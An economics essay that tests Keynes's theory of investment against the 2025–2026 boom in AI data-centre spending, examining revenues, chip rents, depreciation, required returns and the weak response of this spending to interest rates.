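Keynes objected to raising interest rates in a boom partly because it would stop sensible projects. He also thought that people who blamed slumps on over-investment confused two meanings of the word, which he separates in *Notes on the Trade Cycle*. Strictly, it means that capital has become so abundant that no further addition could repay its cost even at full employment, and he believed this had never happened. More loosely, it means investment that will disappoint its owners. He saw this kind in booms, some of it in the wrong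 places, in countries that could still use more capital. He therefore wanted a lower interest rate, which might allow the boom to last. He aimed to abolish slumps and keep the economy "permanently in a quasi-boom".

Keynes argued most over the slump that began in 1929. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, blamed it on cheap credit from 1927, which had financed bad investments that higher interest rates could not undo. According to Skidelsky's *How would Keynes have analysed the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009?*, Keynes warned in August 1928 that raising rates to stop speculation might cause a depression by checking new investment. He later said that this had happened. His explanation gives interest rates a bigger role in starting a slump than chapter 22 does, so 1929 is an awkward example of his own theory.

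Keynes accepted that raising rates in a boom might be "the lesser evil" if governments would not change how they managed investment and consumption, because it could prevent some of the waste. He still disliked the idea a year later. In a January 1937 article that Bortz describes, he argued that raising short-term rates to deter a boom also raises long-term rates and is hard to reverse. He preferred that governments keep public investment projects ready for the first signs of weakness.

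### Five predictions

Keynes did not draw up a list of predictions, but chapters 12 and 22 imply five that one can check against AI capital spending.

1. **Spending responds more to revised expectations than to interest rates.** A fair test compares changes of ordinary size, because a large enough rise in rates would stop almost anything.
2. **Optimism overshoots.** During the boom, firms expect more from new capital than it goes on to earn. This has to hold on average, since some projects fail in any year.
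3. **The fall is abrupt.** Expected yields collapse suddenly, and spending follows as fast as contracts allow. Recoveries have no equally sharp turning point.
4. **Rate cuts do not quickly revive spending.** They help later, once confidence has begun to return.
5. **The length of the slump depends on how long the assets last.** If demand keeps growing, spending on chips should recover before spending on buildings.

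The prediction of overshooting has weaker support in Keynes than the other predictions. Bortz notes that Keynes writes of errors of optimism and pessimism in chapter 22, but only of how flimsy forecasts are in the 1937 article. A flimsy forecast may be too low as easily as too high. In chapter 12 Keynes does say that investments have probably disappointed the hopes behind them, even in prosperous times, but he gives no figures.

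Keynes describes the kind of news that might start a collapse, but he has no way of working out when it will come or how far spending will fall. He also says that long-term expectations are often steady, so his theory is compatible with an AI boom that ends next month or one that continues through 2027. After any fall in spending, someone can say that expectations must have changed, so the theory can be properly tested only if somebody measured those expectations beforehand.

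### What the rival theories predict

The neoclassical model of investment that the economist Dale Jorgenson developed in the 1960s would explain some of the same events differently. In this model, a firm compares the revenue that a unit of capital adds each year with its user cost, the yearly cost of holding it. User cost is roughly the asset's price multiplied by the sum of the required return and the depreciation rate. At a required return of 6% and depreciation of 20%, a server that costs 100 has a user cost of 26 a year. If the required return rises by one point, the user cost rises to 27 and, on a common version of the model, firms want almost 4% fewer servers. A company that owns 100 servers and orders 30 a year would order nearly four fewer, a cut of about an eighth, and then go back to its normal rate.

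In this model, spending depends mainly on interest rates, taxes and equipment prices. Expectations also matter, since firms that foresee a fall in chip prices will count it as depreciation. Spending should fall when the user cost rises and recover when it falls, so a rate cut should raise spending fairly soon, whereas Keynes expects a delay.

James Tobin proposed in 1969 that investment depends on q, the market value of a firm's capital divided by what it would cost to replace. Investing is profitable when q is above one. Keynes had made nearly the same comparison, between the cost of building a business and the price of buying one. But economists who use q usually treat the market value as a sound estimate of future earnings, and assume that firms change their spending gradually because rapid changes are expensive. If they are right, high share prices should be followed by high spending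 and then by high profits, whereas Keynes would expect the spending but would not count on the profits.

The accelerator theory explains investment without relying on firms' expectations about the distant future. Firms want capital in proportion to their sales, so they buy new capital in proportion to the growth of sales. Suppose each unit of demand for computing needs one server, and demand rises from 100 to 150 in the first year, to 200 in the second and to 220 in the third. Leaving replacements aside, firms buy 50 servers, then 50 again, then 20, so orders fall by 60% in the third year even though demand grows by 10%.

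The accelerator can produce a fall as abrupt as any Keynes describes, and Keynes accepted the mechanism, writing in the 1937 article that rising consumption tends to stimulate further investment. But on the accelerator theory, spending turns down when demand growth has slowed or firms see that it is about to, whereas in Keynes's theory it can collapse while sales are still growing as fast as before, because people have stopped believing that the growth will last or be profitable.

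Finally, booms and busts may be reasonable responses to news. Firms learn of a promising technology and build for it, then stop when they learn that it will earn less than they had hoped. Posner argues in The New Republic that buying a house in the early 2000s was not irrational, because almost no one in authority warned of a bubble in American house prices, and that a crash can follow from a cascade of mistakes by rational people. Bad news can arrive suddenly, so an abrupt fall in AI spending would fit this theory as well as it fits Keynes's.

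Keynes's theory and rational expectations predict different patterns of error. Rational forecasters can be badly wrong about a single boom, but over many booms they should be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic, and nobody should be able to predict their errors from what was known at the time. Keynes expects forecasters to be too optimistic in boom after boom. He also expects opinion to swing violently on news that makes little difference to what the assets will earn, whereas rational investors would change their plans only as much as the news justified. A single AI bust could not show whether forecasters are generally too optimistic, but it could show whether the news that triggered it was important enough to explain it.

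## What AI data centres are expected to earn

The prospective yield of a data centre depends on how much computing it sells, at what price, what it costs to run and how many years its equipment brings in revenue. Owners publish few forecasts of these, but they do publish revenue, contracts and accounting assumptions, from which an outsider can roughly infer what the builders must be expecting.

### What customers pay for AI

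Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances when it listed its shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus that Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

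*OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. That implies revenue of about $10 billion for OpenAI, which is still private. At that quarter's pace, the two companies together were taking in about $108 billion a year.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. The company ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. In October the press had reported that OpenAI expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2, the company's latest model, which several early testers disliked.

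Annualised revenue is a loose measure because a company calculates it by scaling up its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does this. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI's two flat months after a quarter of nearly 50% growth may be only a pause. Customers may also have gone to Anthropic or Google, which would hurt OpenAI but make little difference to data-centre owners as a group.

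Figures for the whole market suggest that people are using far more AI and paying less per token, the fragment of text that models read and write. Paid use of large models, measured in tokens, rose 79% from October to November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average price per token fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October. The average price falls when users switch to cheaper models as well as when sellers cut prices. If spending kept growing 8% a month, it would be about 2.5 times as high after a year.

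Anthropic earns most of its revenue from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). When customers pay by use, revenue can rise twelvefold in a year, but it can also fall quickly because customers can cut their spending at any time by using less.

### Counting the same dollar twice

The cloud companies' sales are growing fast too. Chittum reports that third-quarter revenue more than doubled from a year earlier at Google Cloud and grew 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon told investors that its cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

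Adding together these sales and the developers' sales would count much of the money twice. When a bank pays Anthropic for Claude, Anthropic passes part of the payment to Google or Amazon for computing, which record it as cloud revenue. The yield of the whole build-out depends on how much of the money comes from people who use AI and how much from investors.

Investors supplied much of the money that AI companies paid for data centres in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Microsoft would record the same revenue whether the money came from ChatGPT's subscribers or from OpenAI's shareholders, but the shareholders may stop providing it sooner.

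OpenAI still depends on investors and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Anthropic relies on them much less, since its customers' payments almost covered its operating costs in the third quarter. The investment firm InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Some of those businesses are probably start-ups spending investors' money.

Meta has to earn its return mostly from its own products. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors its AI model, Muse, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta says this will make Muse profitable once revenue has grown large enough, so the yield Meta expects depends on a cost reduction and a revenue stream that do not exist yet.

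### What a chip rents for

In mid-October 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the lower price, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in about $24,000.

That is a lot for a chip that went on sale in 2022. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and estimates that it would earn $27,000 to $70,000 in rent over three years, or $1.03 to $2.66 an hour. The October price was above this range. The rent also has to pay for the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity, so the owner does not recover the whole investment in a year.

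Newer equipment earns far more, but only on short contracts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, and he used a figure of $40 billion a year for its revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that revenue figure with the prices that builders disclose. CoreWeave gets about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, which is the same rate as Huang's. IREN gets just over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

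Running costs are small by comparison. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run one megawatt all year costs about $0.9 million. The table applies Keynes's formula to these prices. It assumes that a megawatt costs $50 million to build and $2 million a year to run, including repairs and staff, and is worth nothing after five years.

| Contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt | m |
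|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months, if renewed at the same price | $40 million | 71% |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | about $18.5 million | 19% |
| Nscale, average | $13.45 million | 5% |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | −8% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because the building will last longer than five years and some of these contracts may cover cheaper equipment. Even so, the same kind of asset looks very profitable at the short-term price and a poor investment at some of the long-term prices.

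The gap between prices in short and long contracts is about the closest thing the industry has to a published long-term expectation. If the $40 million price fell by 40% every year, it would average $18.4 million over five years, almost exactly what IREN's contract with Nvidia pays. Buyers and sellers may not expect so steep a fall, because an owner will accept less in return for five years of certain income, and the companies did not all sign at the same time. Even so, the long contracts imply that multiplying today's short-term price by five overvalues a new data centre.

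### How long the chips last

Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years. Storm thinks AI chips risk becoming economically obsolete within two or three, because Nvidia brings out a new generation every year, and he quotes the economist David McWilliams, who calls the hardware "digital lettuce". Storm also cites the investor Michael Burry, who accused AI companies in a post on X on 10 November 2025 of assuming unrealistically low depreciation to boost their profits.

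The assumed life of the equipment has a large effect on profits. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter. Depreciation on that spending is $5.6 billion a year over six years, or $11.1 billion a year over three. If Alphabet bought at this rate for a whole year and used the shorter life, its pre-tax profit would be about $5.6 billion a quarter lower. It earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter.

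The total depreciation charge over a server's life is the same either way, so assuming a longer life only moves profit from later years to earlier ones. But while purchases keep growing, new servers with too small a charge outnumber old ones with too large a charge. If Burry is right, reported profits are therefore most inflated during the boom, when Keynes's investors are using current profits as their guide to the future.

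The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a chip's life. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2.74 an hour, the rent could fall by about 95% before the owner would save money by switching it off. These figures make six years of use quite believable. H100s also still rent well four years after their launch, which counts against Storm's estimate of two or three years.

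A chip can run for six years and still earn most of its money early. If its rent falls by 40% a year, 82% of its six-year revenue arrives in the first three years. The usual accounting method spreads the chip's cost evenly over the six years, so only half of it has been written off by then. Burry could therefore be right that Alphabet's profits are overstated, even if its servers run for as long as Alphabet expects.

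The high rents of 2026 came during a shortage, so they don't show what a four-year-old chip will earn once new ones are easy to get.

### How much income $755 billion needs

Suppose the five companies want a 10% return on the $755 billion they planned to spend in 2026. If the equipment earns the same net income every year for n years, the income required each year is

A = 755 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−n)

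| Life of the assets | Net income needed each year | Total over the life |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $173 billion | $1,040 billion |
| Five years | $199 billion | $996 billion |
| Three years | $304 billion | $911 billion |

Shortening the life from five years to three raises the income needed each year by half. These amounts are after running costs, so revenue has to be higher.

The table somewhat overstates the requirement because it assumes that buildings wear out as quickly as chips. If a third of the money goes on buildings and power connections that last 20 years, the requirement falls to about $162 billion with equipment that lasts five years and $232 billion with equipment that lasts three. Counting only the roughly $600 billion that is probably for AI, and again assuming that everything lasts equally long, gives $158 billion for a five-year life and $241 billion for a three-year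 life.

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue at an annual rate of $108 billion in the third quarter. Paying all of it to the data-centre owners would have covered a little over half of the $199 billion. The owners have other customers, and AI may increase what they earn from their own search, advertising and office software, but they do not report that income separately.

The five companies also need income from what they bought in earlier years. If spending reaches $1,090 billion in 2027, their purchases from 2024 to 2027 will need to earn about $647 billion of net income in 2028, assuming each purchase lasts five years. If purchases last only three years, those from 2024 will have reached the end of their lives, but the rest will need to earn $895 billion. A company growing as Anthropic did over the past year would make these sums look reachable, but one growing as OpenAI did in October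 and November would fall far short.

### Storm's case that the spending cannot pay

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that the AI investment bubble must burst. His paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking gives four reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

**Revenue will never cover the cost.** Storm cites a calculation by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz that OpenAI would need revenue of $983 billion in 2030, up from $13 billion in 2025, to support the $1.4 trillion of infrastructure it had planned. Revenue would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year, reaching $31 billion in 2026 and $73 billion in 2027. OpenAI has probably met the 2026 figure. It took in about $17 billion over the second and third quarters, and a fourth quarter at the current pace would add $12.5 billion, so it needed less than $2 billion from the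 first. It will miss the 2027 figure unless growth returns.

Storm also cites JPMorgan's estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on its investment up to 2030. That estimate may be too low, because a 10% return on $5 trillion of investment is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion a year to run the equipment and replace it as it wears out.

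An arithmetic error by Storm makes the outlook seem worse than it was. He says that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and puts this at about 4 million people. The correct figure is 40 million, and at $20 a month they would pay $9.6 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users by December 2026, according to Huxiu.

This argument also concerns the cost of inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. Storm used figures from the writer Ed Zitron, who found that OpenAI had spent more than $12.4 billion on inference at Microsoft over seven quarters, while its revenue was at least $6.8 billion. The price of a token had fallen by about 98% since late 2022, but newer models used over 100 times as many tokens to answer a typical business query. Storm concluded that total costs would keep rising faster than revenue.

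He may still be right about OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, more than its revenue. But at least one developer, Anthropic, can sell AI for more than it costs to provide. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and would have made about $1.4 billion in the third without a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

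Storm was right to expect pressure on prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

**The companies will have to borrow on a huge scale.** They have run short of spare cash. The free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Borrowing is dangerous only if the data centres earn too little to repay the debt, so this reason depends on the first reason.

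**Construction delays raise the yield of data centres that are already running.** Storm expects shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and skilled workers to stretch building times from about two years to seven or more. While new data centres are hard to build, existing ones can charge more. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry is building far too much capacity and will end up in a price war, though the shortage could later turn into a glut.

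**Language models will not get much better.** This was the weakest of the four arguments, and it has failed, because models kept improving quickly through 2026. Storm had argued that adding chips and data was already bringing diminishing returns, and that general-purpose models would never be reliable enough for serious work. Anthropic has since warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Storm had also relied on an MIT report in which 95% of companies' AI pilot projects did nothing for revenue growth. But over 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic $100,000 or more in the previous twelve months, and its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Customers can be too optimistic as well, but few firms increase their spending that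 much on a product that does not work.

His conclusion could come true even if the last premise is false. If several companies sell excellent models, competition may lower prices so that most of the benefit goes to users rather than to the owners of the data centres.

### Whether demand exceeds supply

The builders usually reply that they can sell all the computing they have. Anthropic's accounts support this claim. The company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts. It is unlikely to have paid the higher price if cheaper capacity had been idle.

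By late November there were signs that the shortage might be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, but EconoTimes's article on November's token prices reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen. The two articles may cover different chips or types of contract, and a few weeks of mixed prices are not enough to show whether the shortage is ending.

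Even a severe shortage of compute today is weak evidence of what a server will earn in its fourth year. For those later earnings, data-centre owners rely on contracts with AI developers. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion with Google's cloud. About $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

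Google's income from such a contract is only as secure as Anthropic's forecast of its own sales, even if it looks secure to Google. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could pay the first year's bill even if its sales stopped growing. To pay for the later years, it needs many more customers or much more spending from the ones it has.

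## Does AI investment respond to interest rates?

How much a data centre has to earn depends partly on the return its owner requires, and most economic models assume that the required return rises and falls with interest rates. If it does, a central bank can slow the build-out by raising rates. Keynes thought interest rates affected investment, but much less than changes in what companies expect to earn.

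### What finance chiefs say they would do

In September 2012, Duke University and *CFO Magazine* asked finance chiefs at American companies how far their borrowing costs would have to fall before they started or enlarged an investment project, and how far the costs would have to rise before they delayed or stopped one. The finance chiefs had to assume that demand and other conditions in their industry stayed the same. In *Do CFOs Think Investment is Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (2013), Sharpe and Suarez, two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, analysed 517 replies from firms outside finance. The table gives their results.

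| Change in borrowing costs needed | Firms that would invest more after a fall | Firms that would invest less after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3% | 6% |
| 1 point | 5% | 10% |
| 2 points | 8% | 15% |
| 3 points | 5% | 11% |
| More than 3 points | 11% | 20% |
| No change would be enough | 68% | 38% |

Of the finance chiefs who said that no rate cut would change their investment plans, 32% had plenty of cash or did not rely on debt for extra spending. Another 27% said that rates were already very low or that their projects earned far more than the interest rate, and 17% said they invested according to demand or long-term plans. Short-term rates were close to zero in 2012, so the answers about cuts may not apply when rates are higher. The answers about rate rises are more useful for 2026, and they also suggest that investment responds weakly to rates.

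People do not always do what they say they would, but a follow-up question provided a rough check. In September 2013, when long-term rates were about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, the survey's organisers asked finance chiefs how their firms had reacted. *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2014) reports that the replies broadly confirmed the earlier ones.

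Even so, total investment could respond more than the typical firm does. If all firms are the same size, and the 16% that react to a one-point rise each cut their spending by a quarter, total spending falls by 4%. Sharpe and Suarez acknowledge that their results do not rule this out.

Firms that planned to borrow were more sensitive to interest rates than those that did not, and firms that expected fast revenue growth were less sensitive than the rest. Size and industry made no clear difference. The later version of the study, *Why Isn’t Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2021), also found the weakest response among firms that did not expect to borrow and could easily raise money.

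The hyperscalers fit this description fairly well until 2025, because they were growing quickly and paid for most of their building with their own cash. They have since started to borrow heavily, and the economist Menzie Chinn expects this to make them more sensitive to interest rates. The survey suggests the change would be modest, since half of the firms that planned to borrow said even a three-percentage-point rise would not alter their plans.

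### Required returns that rarely change

Many companies approve a project only if they expect it to earn more than a fixed "hurdle rate". Sharpe and Suarez found an average hurdle rate of about 15% in 2012. Surveys since 1985 had found similar rates, although the yield on ten-year US government bonds had fallen from 10% to 2% over that period.

Comparing those surveys is risky, because they asked different firms about different kinds of rate. *Sticky Discount Rates*, by Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, avoids this problem by following about 1,600 listed firms over time, using the required returns they mentioned on calls with investors. Only 15% of firms changed their required return within a year and a half, and 40% within five years. The packaging company Ball, for example, said in 2015 that it had used 9% "for a long time" although its cost of capital was now below 6%. When funding became more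 expensive in the early 2020s, firms told investors so, but the share that changed their required returns hardly rose.

A company with a fixed hurdle rate can ignore interest rates and still react strongly to its own forecasts. The server that costs 100 and earns 30 a year for five years returns 15.2%, so it just clears a 15% hurdle whether the company could borrow at 4% or at 8%. If expected income falls from 30 to 29 a year, the return drops below the hurdle.

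This is the pattern Keynes predicted, but it has a different cause. Fukui and colleagues suggest that firms keep required returns fixed to restrain divisions that want more money, or because the true cost of capital is hard to estimate. These reasons would apply even if long-term forecasts were reliable.

It isn't clear that the hyperscalers behave this way. In the study, the firms with the most rigid rates tended to have several divisions, as the hyperscalers do, but those firms tended to be smaller and to talk less about competition.

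Rigid rates also make investment depend on expected inflation. If a firm requires a 15% return and expects inflation of 3% instead of 2%, its required return after inflation falls from 13% to 12%, so more projects pass. Fukui and colleagues found that investment at firms with rigid rates rose with expected inflation. This effect is probably small in the AI boom. Inflation was high in 2026, but longer-run inflation expectations stayed stable, according to the September edition of the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

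### Evidence from tax changes

Investment does respond to other parts of the cost of capital. Suppose a company that pays tax at 21% can deduct the full cost of a server immediately, instead of a fifth at the end of each year for five years. At 6% interest, the earlier deductions are worth about 3.3% of the server's price. In the neoclassical model, this should encourage investment about as much as a one-point cut in interest rates.

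Sharpe and Suarez review earlier research on how user cost, the yearly cost of holding an asset, affects investment. Studies of total investment over time usually found small effects in the short run, and some found larger ones in the long run. Studies of individual firms generally found larger effects than studies of the whole economy, especially when they used events such as tax reforms as natural experiments.

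The few studies that separated interest rates from taxes and equipment prices generally found that interest rates had no negative effect on investment, while taxes and equipment prices had fairly large effects. In a 1994 study, Cummins, Hassett and Hubbard estimated how firms' investment responded to user cost. Their estimates hardly changed when they replaced each firm's required return with a fixed 4% after inflation, so differences in required returns contributed little to the result.

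Rigid hurdle rates could explain this. A tax break changes a project's expected cash flows, which a company recalculates for every project, but a change in market interest rates may never lead the company to change its hurdle rate. In Keynes's terms, the tax break raises the marginal efficiency of capital. It is also possible that high interest rates do reduce investment but tend to occur when firms are keen to invest, which hides the effect.

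### AI spending while rates rose and fell

The Fed raised its short-term policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to 5.25–5.5% in July 2023. Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers* reports that office construction fell soon after the first increases, while data-centre construction kept growing. The investment firm's chief economist attributes this growth to investors and hyperscalers expecting the returns from AI to exceed the higher cost of capital. That cannot be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT appeared eight months after the first increase. Demand for ordinary cloud computing probably mattered more at first.

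The comparison with offices is still informative, because offices and data centres both last for decades and higher rates should hurt them about equally. But their owners had different expectations, because many office tenants' employees had started working from home while cloud companies wanted more space.

Construction is only a small part of data-centre spending, and the hyperscalers' total capital expenditure did not grow in 2023. Higher interest rates may have contributed to this, but Microsoft spent much more that year while Meta cut back, even though both faced the same Federal Reserve policy.

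Total spending then rose by 51% in 2024. The Fed did not begin to cut rates until September of that year, so the surge began with the policy rate at its highest in more than two decades. The cuts brought the rate down to 3.5–3.75% by the end of 2025 and may have contributed to the boom, but they did not start it.

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said in October 2025 that he did not think data-centre spending was "especially interest-sensitive". He thought companies were building because of long-run assessments of what AI would bring, "not about 25 basis points here or there" (0.25 percentage points). This is close to Keynes's view. On the same day, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported combined third-quarter capex of $78 billion, up 89% from a year earlier. Ma (2025), in *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care*, took this as proof that Powell was right.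 But the companies had spent the money before that day's quarter-point cut, so the figures can't show how they reacted to the cut.

Market interest rates started rising again in 2026, before the Fed acted. In *Fed Fighting FOMO*, published in May, Apollo's chief economist Slok (2026) pointed out that forecasts of the hyperscalers' 2027 capex had kept rising as rates rose, while housing and car sales slowed. Slok concluded that AI spending is not sensitive to higher rates and that the companies are acting from a fear of missing out. The rising forecasts are evidence against a large effect, but we can't tell from them how much faster they would have risen if rates had stayed the same.

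On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4%, its first increase since July 2023. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports that all 12 voting members supported it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta then reported record capex for the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, by Fitzgerald's count.

That record is poor evidence that the companies are indifferent to interest rates, because the quarter ended two weeks after the increase and they had ordered most of the equipment long before. The forecasts they gave in late October are slightly better evidence. Amazon and Alphabet left their plans for the year unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft blamed its small cut on late deliveries. None of this looks like a response to higher rates, though most of 2026's spending was settled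 by then.

As of 6 December 2026, the Fed's policy rate was still 3.75–4%. The Fed had voted ten to two in October to leave it unchanged. Many of the officials who favoured waiting wanted to see whether demand for AI investment would last and how September's rate rise was affecting the economy, according to *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

Traders expected the Fed to raise its interest rate to 4–4.25% at its meeting on 8–9 December. On 4 December, market prices implied a 92.6% chance of a quarter-point increase and a 7.4% chance of a larger one (EconoTimes, 2026, *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%*). American employers had just reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, and traders responded by expecting two further increases in 2027 instead of three (Saphir, 2026, *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week*). The Fed's September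 projections showed no cuts before 2028 (Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*).

### Short-lived equipment and the cost of borrowing

If AI spending responds only weakly to interest rates, the short life of the equipment could explain that without Keynes's view of expectations.

Under the user-cost formula, a one-percentage-point rise in the required return raises the yearly cost of holding a five-year server by about 4%. The formula slightly overstates the effect because it applies interest to the full price every year, even after the owner has earned part of the money back. The table instead uses the fixed yearly income needed to repay the price with interest over the asset's life.

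| Asset costing 100 | Income needed each year at 5% | At 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server lasting three years | 36.7 | 37.4 | 1.9% |
| Server lasting five years | 23.1 | 23.7 | 2.8% |
| Building lasting thirty years | 6.5 | 7.3 | 11.7% |
| Data centre, two thirds five-year equipment and one third thirty-year buildings | 17.6 | 18.2 | 3.9% |

Interest is most of the yearly cost of owning a building but only a small part of the cost of owning a server, which is mostly the purchase price that must be recovered before the server becomes useless. A whole data centre is more like a server in this respect, because equipment accounts for nearly nine tenths of the income the centre has to earn each year.

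A quarter-point rise in interest rates would therefore have little effect on the hyperscalers' spending even if they followed the neoclassical model exactly. If the five firms write off everything they bought from 2022 to 2026 evenly over five years, their capital stock will be worth about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2026. The rise increases the yearly cost of a data centre by about 1%, and in a common version of the model firms then want about 1% less capital. That would mean a one-time reduction of about $11 billion in their orders.

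In October, the four largest companies' combined spending forecasts for 2026 spanned a range of $20 billion, and the total had risen by about $80 billion or more since January. An $11 billion effect would be too small to detect in those figures. Both Keynes's theory and the neoclassical model therefore predict that spending will carry on after a quarter-point rise.

The increase of 2022 and 2023 is a better test because it is the only larger change in rates in this period. Long-term rates, which matter more for investment than the Fed's overnight rate, rose by about 2.5 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, that raises the yearly cost of a data centre by about 10%. If a company's equipment is worth two years of its spending and it wants 9% less capital, it has to cut orders by almost a fifth of a year's spending.

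The hyperscalers' capex stalled in 2023, which is consistent with a real effect of interest rates and counts against the claim that the Fed makes no difference to data centres. But lower rates cannot explain why yearly spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The Fed cut rates by 1.75 points in 2024 and 2025, and even if long-term rates had fallen by as much, the yearly cost of a data centre would have dropped by only about 7%. Something else must have raised spending, whether higher expected earnings, competition or actual growth in demand.

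Shortages can also hide a response to interest rates. If a company would order 100 servers at the old rate and 95 at the new one, but its supplier can deliver only 80, it buys 80 either way.

### How AI spending raises interest rates

Interest rates and AI spending are also hard to disentangle because each affects the other. Data-centre builders compete with other borrowers for money, which pushes up bond yields directly. They also compete with other buyers for chips, copper and electricians, which adds to inflation, and the Fed fights inflation by raising its rate.

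The official record for 2026 links AI investment to both higher bond yields and higher prices. Yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the Federal Reserve's July and September meetings. According to the Fed's minutes, market commentators' explanations included heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure, stronger economic data, the expected path of the Fed's policy rate and geopolitical tension. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, also partly attributed rising yields to AI's demand for capital, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). The Fed's staff thought that the build-out had raised the prices of consumer technology, though they also blamed tariffs and energy costs for high inflation.

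Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* that by October many officials were saying demand from AI was straining supply and raising prices.

In early November the effect was reversed, and doubts about AI lowered expected interest rates within days. Election results raised fears of restrictions on data centres, and the Nasdaq index had its worst day in 19 months. Traders reduced their bets on a December rate rise because weaker AI spending would cool the economy and ease inflation. The implied chance of an increase was about 67% that Thursday and rose to 78% on Friday after a strong jobs report, according to Reuters' *Fed seen sticking to December rate hike after jobs data* (2026).

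When good news about AI raises both investment and interest rates, higher rates can look harmless, or even helpful. Suppose the news leads companies to plan an extra $300 billion of spending, and their borrowing pushes interest rates up by a quarter of a percentage point. The higher rate then discourages $11 billion of that spending. Spending still rises by $289 billion, so someone who overlooked the news might conclude that higher rates encourage investment.

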